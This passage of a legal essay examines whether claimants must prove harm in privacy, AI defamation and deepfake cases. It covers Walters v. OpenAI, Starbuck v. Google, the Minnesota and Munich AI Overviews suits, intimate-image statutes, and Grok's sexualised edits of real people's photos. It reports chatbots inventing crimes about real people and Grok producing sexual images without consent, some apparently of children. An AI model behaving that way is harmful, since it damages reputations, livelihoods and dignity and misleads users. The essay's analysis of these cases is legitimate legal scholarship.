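State courts do not always allow such suits either. In *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a woman could not sue over a receipt that showed more digits of her card number than federal law allows. She had suffered no injury, and the court found that Congress, unlike the Illinois legislature in the biometric act, had not clearly given people like her a right to sue.

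### Loss of control in Europe

Article 82 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from a violation, but sets no fixed sum. The first important case came from Austria, where the postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. One man claimed €1,000 because he was upset to be linked to a party he did not support, although the postal service had not passed the guess on.

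In May 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a violation of the GDPR does not by itself entitle a person to compensation, because Article 82 lists violation, damage and causation as separate conditions. It also held that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness. It later accepted that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused, or a short loss of control over the data, can count as damage.

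In November 2024, the German Federal Court of Justice ruled on a leak from Facebook. Strangers had entered possible phone numbers in bulk into a tool for finding friends, matched them to profiles, and in 2021 published data on about 533 million users. A court in Cologne had rejected one user's claim because he could not show any specific harm. The federal judges held that losing control of the data was itself damage, even if nobody had misused it and he had not been especially anxious. They suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation.

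About six million of the users were in Germany, so paying each €100 would cost roughly €600 million. The result is closer to the Illinois position than the wording of the EU ruling suggests. A company that fails to keep proper records owes nobody compensation, but one that exposes personal data will usually cause a loss of control by doing so. The larger difference is in the amount, since €100 is about a fiftieth of the maximum Illinois sum.

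### Did companies behave better?

White Castle first asked for Cothron's consent, according to her, ten years after the Illinois biometric act took effect. Lawyers had brought few suits under the act before 2015. A large fixed sum seems to have little effect on companies until somebody collects it.

Some companies changed their behaviour once the suits began. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over its face-recognition feature, and in November 2021 it announced that it would close the feature worldwide and delete more than a billion face templates. It cited public concern and unclear regulation, and was also under pressure from regulators, so the Illinois suit was at most one cause. Sony did not sell its face-recognising robot dog in Illinois, and in 2018 Google left the state out when it released a feature that matched selfies to museum portraits. Whether Sony's and Google's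 decisions count as successes depends on how dangerous the products were, and neither looks very dangerous.

A fixed penalty does little to deter callers who are hard to find, such as those who are abroad and hide their numbers. YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received more than 50 billion automated calls in 2024, over thirty years after Congress set the $500 sum in the telephone statute. Many of those calls were lawful reminders from pharmacies and banks, and there might have been more calls without the Act.

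Contrary to one complaint, lawyers did not take most of the money in the largest settlements. In the Anthropic settlement, authors and publishers claimed payment for about 91 per cent of the books. The judge awarded their lawyers just over $101 million, about 7 per cent of the fund, though they had asked for $187.5 million. Two firms she left out of the award are appealing, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. In the Facebook case, about 1.6 million people, nearly a quarter of the class, received roughly $400 each, and the lawyers received 15 per cent of the fund.

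Claim rates seem to be lower in ordinary settlements. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) found that in the median consumer settlement it examined, only 9 per cent of those who had to file a claim did so. People are probably more willing to fill in a form for $400 than for $10. Lawyers also send small businesses letters threatening claims under the California wiretap law. Many of these end in a private payment, but there are no good figures on them. A business that would have won in court may still pay because defending the case would cost more.

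A lawsuit under the Illinois act can restrict a company's conduct as well as make it pay money. Clearview AI sells face recognition to government agencies, using a searchable database of faces it built from photographs on public websites. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under the act, and a 2022 settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with the act. The settlement also let Illinois residents opt out.

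A separate class action sought money, but Clearview had too little to pay a large sum. The plaintiffs' lawyers instead accepted a right to 23 per cent of the company's value, payable if its owners sold it or listed it on a stock exchange. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of any payout, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. The company accepted no new limits on its business. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal in effect made people endorse the conduct they were suing over. A bipartisan group of states also called the deal unfair, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

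Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, set the settlement aside in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the people who were to get one share. He did not object to the stake in Clearview or to the lack of an injunction, since a trial might have used up the company's assets before Clearview paid anyone. The lawyers can therefore negotiate a similar deal that would pay the people in the database more if Clearview's business grew.

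## Should a false AI statement about a real person be enough?

Libel is the old tort that fits AI most easily, because chatbots write about real people and some of what they write is false. The marketing news site PPC Land, in *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, counted at least six lawsuits over such statements in the United States within two years. Judges have disagreed about whether anyone has to believe the accusation, whether a warning label excuses it, and whether the claimant has to have lost anything.

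### A journalist who didn't believe ChatGPT

On 3 May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT instead described a lawsuit that did not exist, in which the foundation's founder was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, for embezzling its money while he was its treasurer and falsifying its records to hide the theft. Walters had never been its treasurer. According to *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025), ChatGPT also supplied the complete text of the imaginary complaint.

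Riehl sat on the foundation's board. He had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings about this. The training data for the version he was using ended before the real lawsuit began. He knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main reasons. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. The old law of libel ignored the actual reader's disbelief, but this judge gave the reasonable reader Riehl's experience, which ruled out believing the answer.

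The judge also found no carelessness, because Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done and did not answer an expert who called OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading. The judge treated him as a public figure because his programme draws 1.2 million listeners in each quarter of an hour. He therefore had to prove actual malice, and could not.

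Walters had a good answer on that last point. A person can be a public figure for one controversy and a private individual for everything else, and he argued that nobody had been discussing embezzlement at the foundation until ChatGPT generated the false claim. OpenAI defined the controversy more broadly as the work of gun-rights groups, in which he was plainly involved. If judges choose the broad definition, a chatbot can fabricate a scandal about anyone with a following in some field, and the victim will have to meet the standard the Supreme Court designed for politicians.

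Georgia law lets a person sue without proving special damage when a libel accuses him of a crime, and Walters relied on that rule. But he had conceded under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage, and the judge held that the concession rebutted the presumption of harm. Walters could not recover punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction. He would therefore have received no damages even if he had won on every other point.

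That is the right result if courts presume harm only because it is hard to trace, but the argument from rights would still support awarding Walters a dollar in damages and a declaration. The Georgia ruling does little to settle that disagreement, because the court also ruled against him on the statement's meaning and on fault. Goldman, who thought the suit should have ended as soon as Walters made his admission, draws only limited lessons from the case.

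### Twenty-two accusations and 2.8 million users

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has many more complaints. In December 2023 he discovered that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee emailed him the same day to ask about the problem. In February 2024 she wrote again to say that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had resigned.

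Google merged Bard into a newer system, Gemini. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and his suit concerns 22 outputs generated between 14 August and 17 October. He says all of them are false, and Google has not argued that any is true.

- Nine accused him of sexual misconduct, including rape and the abuse of a minor.
- Four accused him of stalking, harassing or abusing women, one of them an ex-wife who does not exist. One of the four added a criminal conviction for breaking a restraining order.
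- Four said he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
- The other five said that his nanny had accused him of abuse and neglect, that he had lied about serving in the military, that his criminal record made him a risk to children, that he had a conviction for assault from 2001, and that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

To show publication, Starbuck described two unnamed people who had asked him about things they had read in Google's AI products. He also relied on a Google AI product's answer that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google pointed out that his whole case was that its AI made things up about him, yet he was asking the court to believe this figure.

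In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the claimant's allegations and ask only whether success is possible, which is a very low bar. Adams could not rule out that the system kept count of its users and reported the number correctly. But a chatbot doesn't normally have access to its operator's usage records, so the exact-looking figure may well be invented, as the shooting was.

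Google also relied on the Georgia decision. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the words, only that a reader would understand them as defamatory. She refused to consider the warnings that Google says it shows users, because nobody had yet established which warnings appeared or to whom.

On actual malice, she thought the two letters to the legal department might be enough, though she had not seen them. They might have listed these accusations and reached people who could have fixed the problem and chose not to. She also let Starbuck rely, for now, on the AI's statement that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. That statement deserves no more trust than the user count, and Adams called the theory sensational. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) identifies this use of a chatbot's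 supposed confession as the novel part of the case.

The parties also disagreed about whether Tennessee law applied, since Starbuck lives there and the state no longer presumes damage in libel cases. Adams didn't have to decide, because Starbuck had described specific fears of an attack on his family, made worse by the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk and by death threats against himself, and Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury. So although Starbuck sued for defamation per se, the ruling did not depend on presumed harm. It only allows the suit to proceed. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on that. Starbuck must still find his two witnesses and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the particular people responsible at Google acted with actual malice.

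### Cancelled contracts in Minnesota

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has less need for a presumption of harm. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling. Some said they had searched for the company on Google and read that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. No government body had ever sued it. The accusation came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results.

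The law professor Eugene Volokh's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract with the company suing Google in March 2025, even though its chief executive had assured him that the accusation was false. The company says that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. It put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, though other causes, such as a weaker market for solar panels, could account for part of those amounts. Its lawyers also demanded presumed damages.

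Volokh thinks this case is considerably stronger than the earlier ones, because the company does not seem to be a public figure and can point to money it lost. The case has moved slowly. Google tried to move it to federal court, but on 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota court because Google had missed a thirty-day deadline. The judge did not rule on whether Google is liable.

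Wolf River found its evidence by luck, because the customers who cancelled had already agreed a price and someone rang to ask why they had changed their minds. The company would never have known about people who searched for a solar installer, read about a prosecution and picked another firm.

### Orders to stop in Germany

German law treats compensation for a false statement separately from an order to stop it, while English and American libel law tends to join the two. A person seeking compensation generally has to prove fault, but one who only wants the statement to stop can get an order under sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code without proving fault or loss. She must show that the statement unlawfully infringes her right of personality, which protects among other things her standing in society, and that the defendant is likely to repeat it. Companies have a similar right.

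Two Munich publishers used this rule against Google. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" when someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop. A user who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overviews, reproduced in the German text of the judgment (LG München I, 2026), described subscription traps and invoices that followed imaginary phone calls. One advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to look for a lawyer. The system seems to have confused the publishers with other companies.

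Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and pointed them to an online form, which they filled in. Eight days after the letter, a search still produced much the same text.

Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled for the publishers on 28 May. The judges granted eight of the ten prohibitions the parent company requested, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts usually hold a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment, but the judges refused because the overview was Google's own statement. It organised the material in its own way and connected the publishers with firms that none of the cited pages connected them with.

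The judges gave two further reasons for holding Google responsible. Courts are lenient with search engines because nobody could use the internet without them, but people can manage without AI summaries. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have no adequate remedy, because the owners of the cited pages had not made the statements in the overview. The judges also held, much as in the Artemus Jones case, that the meaning of a statement depends on how an unbiased, reasonable audience understands it, not on what the speaker intends or how the person spoken about takes it.

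Other German rulings suggest limits to liability. The marketing site's later report, PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, mentions a September 2025 Frankfurt case that plastic surgeons lost because the overview was not false when read in full, though the court accepted that Google could be liable for a false one. In June 2026 a Berlin court rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over an overview that recommended cheaper imitations. That overview stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a source. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a note by a German law firm, concludes that a provider's risk increases as its text goes further beyond its sources.

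The Munich ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Google says it will appeal. A company spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews works in general (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

A Hamburg court had already made a similar order in September 2025 against xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on X that Campact, a donation-funded German campaigning organisation, got its funding from taxpayers. The court's preliminary order forbade xAI to repeat this. Taking public money is not a crime or a disgrace, so an English claimant would probably struggle to show that such a statement seriously harmed its reputation. But the statement was false, and it mattered to Campact because its appeal to donors depends on its independence.

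### How far the newspaper comparison goes

A newspaper is liable for libel because people there chose the words and published them, but nobody at Google or OpenAI reads an answer before the user does. That difference matters for fault, but it is a weak reason to say that the company did not publish the answer. The owners of the *Sunday Chronicle* were liable for libelling a man they had never had in mind, and a company that builds a system to write answers and delivers them under its own name has chosen to publish whatever the system writes. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post. A chatbot's invention does not seem to be anyone else's post, and Section 230 was not among the three arguments in Google's motion against Starbuck.

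A deployer's position is less clear. The tax-software firm whose chatbot accuses an accountant of fraud did not build the model, and it may argue that it is like a bookshop, which is usually liable for a defamatory book only if it had reason to know what was in it. But unlike a bookshop, the firm puts its own name on the chatbot, and it chose to let the chatbot talk about accountants.

Under the traditional rule, a private answer to a single user counts as publication, but an answer that the claimant gets by asking about herself does not. Older courts accepted readers whom the claimant had arranged. In 1849 an English court let the Duke of Brunswick sue over a seventeen-year-old newspaper article because his servant had bought a back copy. Chatbots make this very easy to do, since a claimant can ask ten friends to type in her name. A modern English judge would probably dismiss such a claim,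 as the Court of Appeal did with a claim over an online article that only five people in the country had read. A fair rule would count only the answers given to people who had their own reasons to ask.

A small private audience can also help claimants in the United States. The *Gertz* limit on presumed damages does not cover matters of private concern, such as the credit report about Greenmoss Builders. A chatbot's answer to one customer about an unknown accountant looks more like that credit report than a newspaper story. The Georgia judge treated the story about Walters as a matter of public concern, so this question did not arise in his case.

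The comparison with a newspaper is most awkward for AI companies when it comes to disclaimers. In another American case, Google is arguing that ordinary users would not believe that an AI Overview states facts, because of the warnings attached to it (Mealey's' *Google* (2026)). A newspaper could not avoid liability for libel by printing "some of this may be wrong" on its front page. Walters compared OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins by saying that she doesn't know whether a story is true. Volokh argues in the title of one post that words can defame even when readers see a considerable risk of error. That must be right, since people often act on doubtful information, as when a customer choosing between three solar installers drops the one that may have been prosecuted.

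Google told the Munich judges that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The judges replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and that the feature would lose most of its usefulness if everyone had to check everything. That seems the best answer to disclaimers in general, because a company that sells a product as a way of finding things out can't expect a court to assume that nobody is informed by it. Goldman notes that if such warnings were enough, lawsuits of this kind would be over.

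A warning should still matter when the particular reader took it seriously, because it affects how much harm was done. Riehl's experience is a good reason to award Walters very little, but not to say that the accusation had no defamatory meaning.

Walters also argued that OpenAI must be reckless about the truth of its answers because it constantly warns people that they may be false. The judge disagreed, and I think that was right under the Supreme Court's definition of recklessness, which requires the publisher to doubt the particular statement. Knowing that some unidentified answers among millions are wrong is not the same as doubting that statement.

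### Repetition that nobody can trace

A chatbot generates a new answer for each user in private, so a person accused in those answers cannot see who asked, what they read or how often the accusation came up. Someone libelled by a newspaper can buy a copy and read the same words as every other reader. In the Munich case, the overviews of 20 and 26 January differed in wording and in some of the allegations, but the basic accusation stayed the same. The system later produced text warning users not to confuse the shop with a dubious company.

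James Keene's suit against Google in Illinois suggests how long an AI system can keep making false statements about a person. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is the subject of the television series *Black Bird*. He says that in May 2025 AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited Wikipedia, whose article did not say this. In September 2026 a judge let part of his case proceed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his new complaint of 14 October alleges that the false claims continued until at least late September, about a year after the case reached federal court. His allegations have not been proven.

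Such facts strengthen the case for presuming harm, because the claimant's lack of evidence no longer suggests that nothing happened. The company, however, may have records of how many people asked about her, and it can put the same question to its system a few hundred times. If 30 answers in 100 contain the accusation, and 400 people have asked that question, about 120 of them probably read it. The estimate would be rough, since models change and small differences in a question can change the answer, but much better than a number the chatbot produced about itself. A court could order the company to make this estimate, and presume a wide readership if the company refused or had deleted the records.

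### Would liability stop anyone from running a chatbot?

Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent simply by releasing ChatGPT, because it knew ChatGPT would invent things. The Georgia judge answered that on this theory a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for every mistaken output, however much care it took. The theory would therefore impose strict liability, even though it was framed as negligence.

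The judge was right about the label, but the argument is much weaker as a prediction. Most mistakes, such as a wrong date or a broken recipe, give no one a libel claim. Manufacturers still make products despite strict liability for defects, and English newspapers worked for more than a century under a rule that ignored how careful they had been. When Google made a similar prediction in Munich, the judges observed that it had neither explained nor shown why liability would make AI in search engines impossible.

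Much depends on the remedy. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and one in ten million falsely accuses a real person of something serious. That makes 100 accusations a day, or 36,500 a year. If every victim sued and a jury presumed damages of $100,000 each, the company would owe $3.65 billion a year. If each got a dollar, it would owe $36,500 plus large lawyers' fees. The Munich judges ordered Google to bear 80 per cent of the legal costs, but it faces a fine only if it disobeys the injunction, so that case is weak evidence of whether a developer could survive American jury awards.

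Liability without proof of damage could also harm readers. A company that must pay for every false accusation may stop its system from saying anything bad about anyone, including true things that people need to know before they hire a builder or vote.

### Notice, then blocking

Volokh's proposal tries to avoid both extremes. A person who finds a false statement about herself would notify the company, which would then have to stop its system from producing that statement. If the company refused, it could be liable for later outputs that repeat it. This suits American law because a company that has received a convincing notice can no longer say it didn't know the statement was false. The company could comply without retraining the model by adding code that checks answers before users see them.

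*Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, extends the argument about libel to other falsehoods, such as invented quotations from medical authorities, and to "false light", an American tort about statements that distress a person without damaging her reputation. It suggests that distress alone may not justify putting pressure on AI companies, but that if they already have a blocking system for libel, using it for these cases too would add little burden. The post also suggests that a company might be negligent if it does not automatically check whether the quotations in its answers are real.

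Blocking one sentence is easy, but the AI can repeat the accusation in other words, and a filter broad enough to catch every version may also block harmless answers about the same person or others who share her name. Starbuck's and Keene's allegations, if true, suggest that notifying a company does not always work, even when the company is as rich as Google. They don't show whether Google could not fix the problem or did not try hard enough.

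A company may also be unable to tell whether a complaint is honest, and real fraudsters will send notices too. In the Munich case, Google said it could not tell whether the publishers had any link to the dubious firms. The judges thought it could at least have compared its own text with the pages it cited and seen that they did not support it. That check settles many cases without investigating the person. If the system has no source for an accusation of crime, the company loses little by removing the accusation. The check doesn't help when the source itself is wrong, and in that case the complaint should go to whoever wrote the source.

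The larger gap is that a notice rule doesn't cover harm done before the notice. Wolf River learned of the accusation because customers had already left, so the rule would have protected its next contracts but not the ones it had lost. A person who never hears what a chatbot says about her can't send a notice. Where a private claimant can prove a loss like Wolf River's, ordinary negligence law seems the right way to recover it, although the Georgia ruling shows how hard it is to prove what a careful developer would have done.

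### Where each argument holds

Presuming harm makes sense only if more than about half of victims are harmed, and a false answer given privately to one user probably causes harm much less often than that. The user may know the person and laugh, as the accountant's client did, or may be a stranger who will never deal with them. Nobody has measured how often such answers cause harm, but in Walters a serious accusation reached one reader and did none.

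A false accusation must be much more likely to cause harm when a system repeatedly gives it to people who look up a business or a professional by name. Those people are often about to spend money or offer a job, and they rarely tell the accused what they read. If the claimant shows that the accusation recurs in answers to questions a customer would ask, a court would have good reason to presume harm and let the company use its records to rebut the presumption. English judges already do something close to this when they infer serious harm from a grave accusation and a large readership.

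The argument from rights is harder to apply to reputation than to a body or a home. Reputation consists of what other people think, and nobody has a right to control that. If the only reader disbelieved the story, the victim's reputation is unchanged. But she has a strong interest in not having a company falsely tell people she is a criminal, and the limits of that interest are fairly clear, because a court can usually test a factual accusation against evidence. It can't test opinions that way, so the Munich judges treat them much more leniently.

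That interest justifies ordering a company to stop without proof of loss or fault, as in Germany, because the company has no legitimate use for a false accusation. It does not justify a large award for an error that nobody at the company knew about. Steel suggested that an innocent wrongdoer who then refuses to acknowledge the wrong may owe more than a token sum. A developer refuses in this way if it leaves a false accusation of fraud in place after clear notice from the accountant. She would get no money for the answer her client laughed at, though she could get an order if the system was likely to produce it again. If the system made the same accusation a month after her letter, she should be able to claim damages without finding a client who believed it.

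## Should an AI-made sexual image or imitation of a real person be enough?

A chatbot's false accusation of fraud resembles an ordinary libel, but a fake nude picture of the same accountant fits the old torts badly. If the picture is labeled as fake, it need not make anyone believe anything false about her. Privacy law mostly protects true secrets, and the picture reveals none because the body in it is not hers. Copyright may not help her either, because the rights in the source photograph usually belong to whoever took it. Legislatures have therefore created new claims, and they have gone further here than for any other kind of AI output. Some have explicitly removed the need to prove damage.

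### British Columbia's online tribunal

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act came into force in January 2024. Under section 3, distributing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, is a wrong that is "actionable without proof of damage". Under section 2, people can expect privacy in an altered image, so the Act covers fakes. It doesn't cover someone who makes a fake without distributing it or threatening to.

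Victims can go to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes online. They need neither a lawyer nor proof of harm, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Intimate Images Protection Act*. CTV News' *B.C. man awarded $5,000 in damages* describes the first decision, in which a man had sent a "nearly nude" picture of himself during a flirtatious exchange and an anonymous account posted it publicly. The tribunal awarded him C$5,000, the most it could give on such a claim, and ordered the image destroyed. It awarded the same sum to a woman whose pictures were stolen from her phone, although it said cases like hers can be worth far more, according to BC Injury Law's *$5,000 In Damages Awarded For “Reprehensible and Disgusting” Stealing of Intimate Images*.

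An award at the maximum shows little about how much a tribunal thinks a wrong is worth. CFJC Today's *B.C. hikes damage limit to $75,000* (2026) reported that British Columbia raised the limit to C$75,000 in March 2026. Claimants have begun to ask for more. Daily Hive's *'Living in fear'* (2026) covers a woman who claimed C$50,000 from a former partner. He admitted sending her photos to strangers from an internet forum but said he never meant them to be posted online.

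A case involving an altered image is awkward for the Act. A transgender woman, identified as AQ, complained about three pictures shared by an anti-trans activist. The tribunal accepted two of them as intimate images and awarded her C$7,500, according to CTV News' *Trans woman wins intimate images case at B.C. tribunal*. One showed her head on a masculine body. iNFOnews reports that the tribunal found the activist's clear purpose was to depict her as a man, but considered the picture "relatively benign" and not particularly explicit. The picture was cruel because of what it asserted about her sex. The tribunal had used a law about sexual exposure to punish an insult in a political quarrel, and because nobody had to prove damage, the mildness of the picture was no defence.

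The tribunal can also act against websites. In September 2025 it ordered the social network X to pay C$100,000 because X had hidden an intimate image from viewers in Canada but left it up for the rest of the world.

### Australia's privacy tort

Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue for a serious invasion of privacy. Mondaq's *Statutory tort for serious invasion of privacy* sets out what the claimant must prove. The defendant must have intentionally or recklessly intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her, where she could reasonably expect privacy. The invasion must be serious, and her interest in privacy must outweigh any competing public interest. She need not prove damage. A court can award her up to A$478,550 for distress and other non-financial harm, or up to the maximum in a defamation case if that is higher.

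This rule is narrower than British Columbia's because it excludes careless and trivial invasions. It can still cover fakes, because information about a person counts whether or not it is true. McDonald's *NSW privacy law and the new tort of serious invasion of privacy* lists AI deepfakes among the problems the tort may cover. Nobody can sue a defendant who was under 18 at the time, an exemption that will matter a great deal in practice because many of the people who make fake nudes of schoolgirls are schoolboys.

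The first published decision, *Kurraba Group v Williams*, did not involve AI. On 7 October 2025 Judge Judith Gibson of the New South Wales District Court granted an urgent temporary injunction against a man who had put a company chief executive's wedding photos online. Thomson Geer's *Privacy law in action* (2025) describes this as part of an alleged "campaign of extortion". According to Leder, Austin and colleagues, she reasoned that people intend wedding photos to be private, and that the couple were not public figures and had never planned to publish theirs. She only had to find a serious question to try, so the decision gives no guidance on damages. Shortly before the statute took effect, a court in Victoria had recognised a similar claim under judge-made law and awarded A$30,000, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable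 Right*.

David Pocock, an independent senator, thinks the existing tort leaves too much out. His My Face, My Rights bill, introduced on 24 November 2025, would create a tort of wrongfully using or disclosing deepfake material, sexual or not, and a system of complaints and removal orders (Dundas Lawyers' *Bill to allow victims of AI deepfakes to sue for emotional damages*). Biometric Update's *Australian MP wants to follow Denmark* reports that claimants would have to prove "emotional harm". If so, the bill would require more proof of damage than the existing tort does. Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025* (2025) lists the bill as under deliberation since its introduction.

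### The American statute and the bills that would extend it

Since October 2022, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images* has let people sue anyone who discloses an intimate image of them without their consent, if the discloser knew there was no consent or recklessly disregarded whether there was. They can choose to recover either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal fees.

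A claimant can win without proving any loss. In *Aaron v. Ferrell*, decided in July 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, Lakeshia Aaron had sent a private video of herself to a romantic partner. Teresa Ferrell, another woman in his life, obtained it and shared it in a Facebook group chat. Aaron told the court that she claimed no actual damages and wanted the $150,000. Ferrell argued that Aaron had sent the video without any conditions and had posted sexual pictures of herself elsewhere. The judge ruled for Aaron because he refused to infer consent from her silence and considered her other posts irrelevant to a video she had chosen to send privately.

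Aaron's video was real, and no appeal court has settled whether the statute also covers fakes. The statute protects a person "whose body appears in whole or in part" in the picture, and a fake may contain nothing of the claimant except her face. A New Jersey schoolgirl sued a classmate under the statute in 2024, alleging that he had used AI to make nude pictures from her photographs.

The DEFIANCE Act would settle this question. The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's images. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a tracker of politicians' statements, reports that the House had not voted by 2 December. It lists eight serving members of Congress on record in favour, none against and 525 with no public position. Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November to ask for a vote (CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*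 (2026)). Unless it is enacted first, the bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, as an earlier version did two years before.

The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, already makes it a crime to publish sexual fakes of real people, and since May 2026 it has required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Victims can't sue under it. For fakes of adults, prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused some, so a victim suing under the DEFIANCE Act would have less to prove about harm.

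Two other bills treat a person's face and voice as something she owns. The No AI FRAUD bill, introduced in the House in January 2024, never left committee. It excused uses that did only negligible harm but deemed sexually explicit depictions harmful in themselves. The U.S. Congress' *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) covers realistic digital replicas of anyone's voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 18 June (Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026)) and rewrote the text before sending it to the full Senate. The fixed sums in the table below come from S&P Global, and the other details come from the bill as introduced.

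| Law or bill | Position in December 2026 | Proof of damage | State of mind | Money | Possible defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, Intimate Images Protection Act | In force | "actionable without proof of damage" | None in the words that define the wrong | Up to C$75,000 at the tribunal | Anyone who distributes or threatens to |
| Australia, privacy tort | In force | "actionable without proof of damage" | Intent or recklessness | Up to A$478,550, or the defamation maximum if higher, for non-financial harm | Anyone who intrudes or misuses information, except under-18s and some exempt groups such as journalists |
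| Australia, My Face, My Rights bill | Introduced; listed as under deliberation | "emotional harm", according to Biometric Update | Not settled | Court's assessment; separate penalties of A$165,000 for individuals and up to A$825,000 for companies | Anyone who uses or discloses a deepfake |
| US, 15 U.S.C. 6851 | In force | "actual damages" or "liquidated damages", at the claimant's choice | Knowledge or recklessness about consent | $150,000 or actual loss | Anyone who discloses |
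| US, DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate; no House vote | None for sharing. For making alone, actual or likely harm | Knowledge or recklessness about consent and, for making alone, about harm | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to assault, stalking or harassment; or actual loss plus profits | Anyone who makes, shares, holds in order to share, or requests and receives |
| US, NO FAKES Act | Approved by a Senate committee | Fixed sum available instead of actual loss | Knowledge, or deliberate avoidance of it | $5,000 to $25,000 per violation; up to $750,000 for platforms | Anyone who makes a replica public; sellers of some cloning tools |
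| US, No AI FRAUD bill | Lapsed in January 2025 | Sexually explicit depictions counted as harm in themselves | Knowledge, except for sellers of cloning services | $5,000 per violation, $50,000 for cloning services, or actual loss | Publishers of replicas; sellers of cloning services |

### What Grok did

In late December 2025, X added an image editor built on Grok, xAI's chatbot. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how a stranger could take an ordinary photo from somebody's post, have Grok sexualise it, and circulate the result on the same site. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok posted the pictures in public, including some that showed children. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, joined in and promoted the "trend", according to Techdirt's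 *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026).

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the images that Grok generated on X over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in that time, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. The group counted people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised. It did not examine the prompts, so its figure includes invented people and users who were editing pictures of themselves. Nobody has published a reliable count of real people shown in such images without their consent.

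On 9 January X limited image requests on the site to paying users, and five days later it said Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters journalists who tested Grok afterwards found it still often did so, even when told the person had not consented. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and in February French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices.

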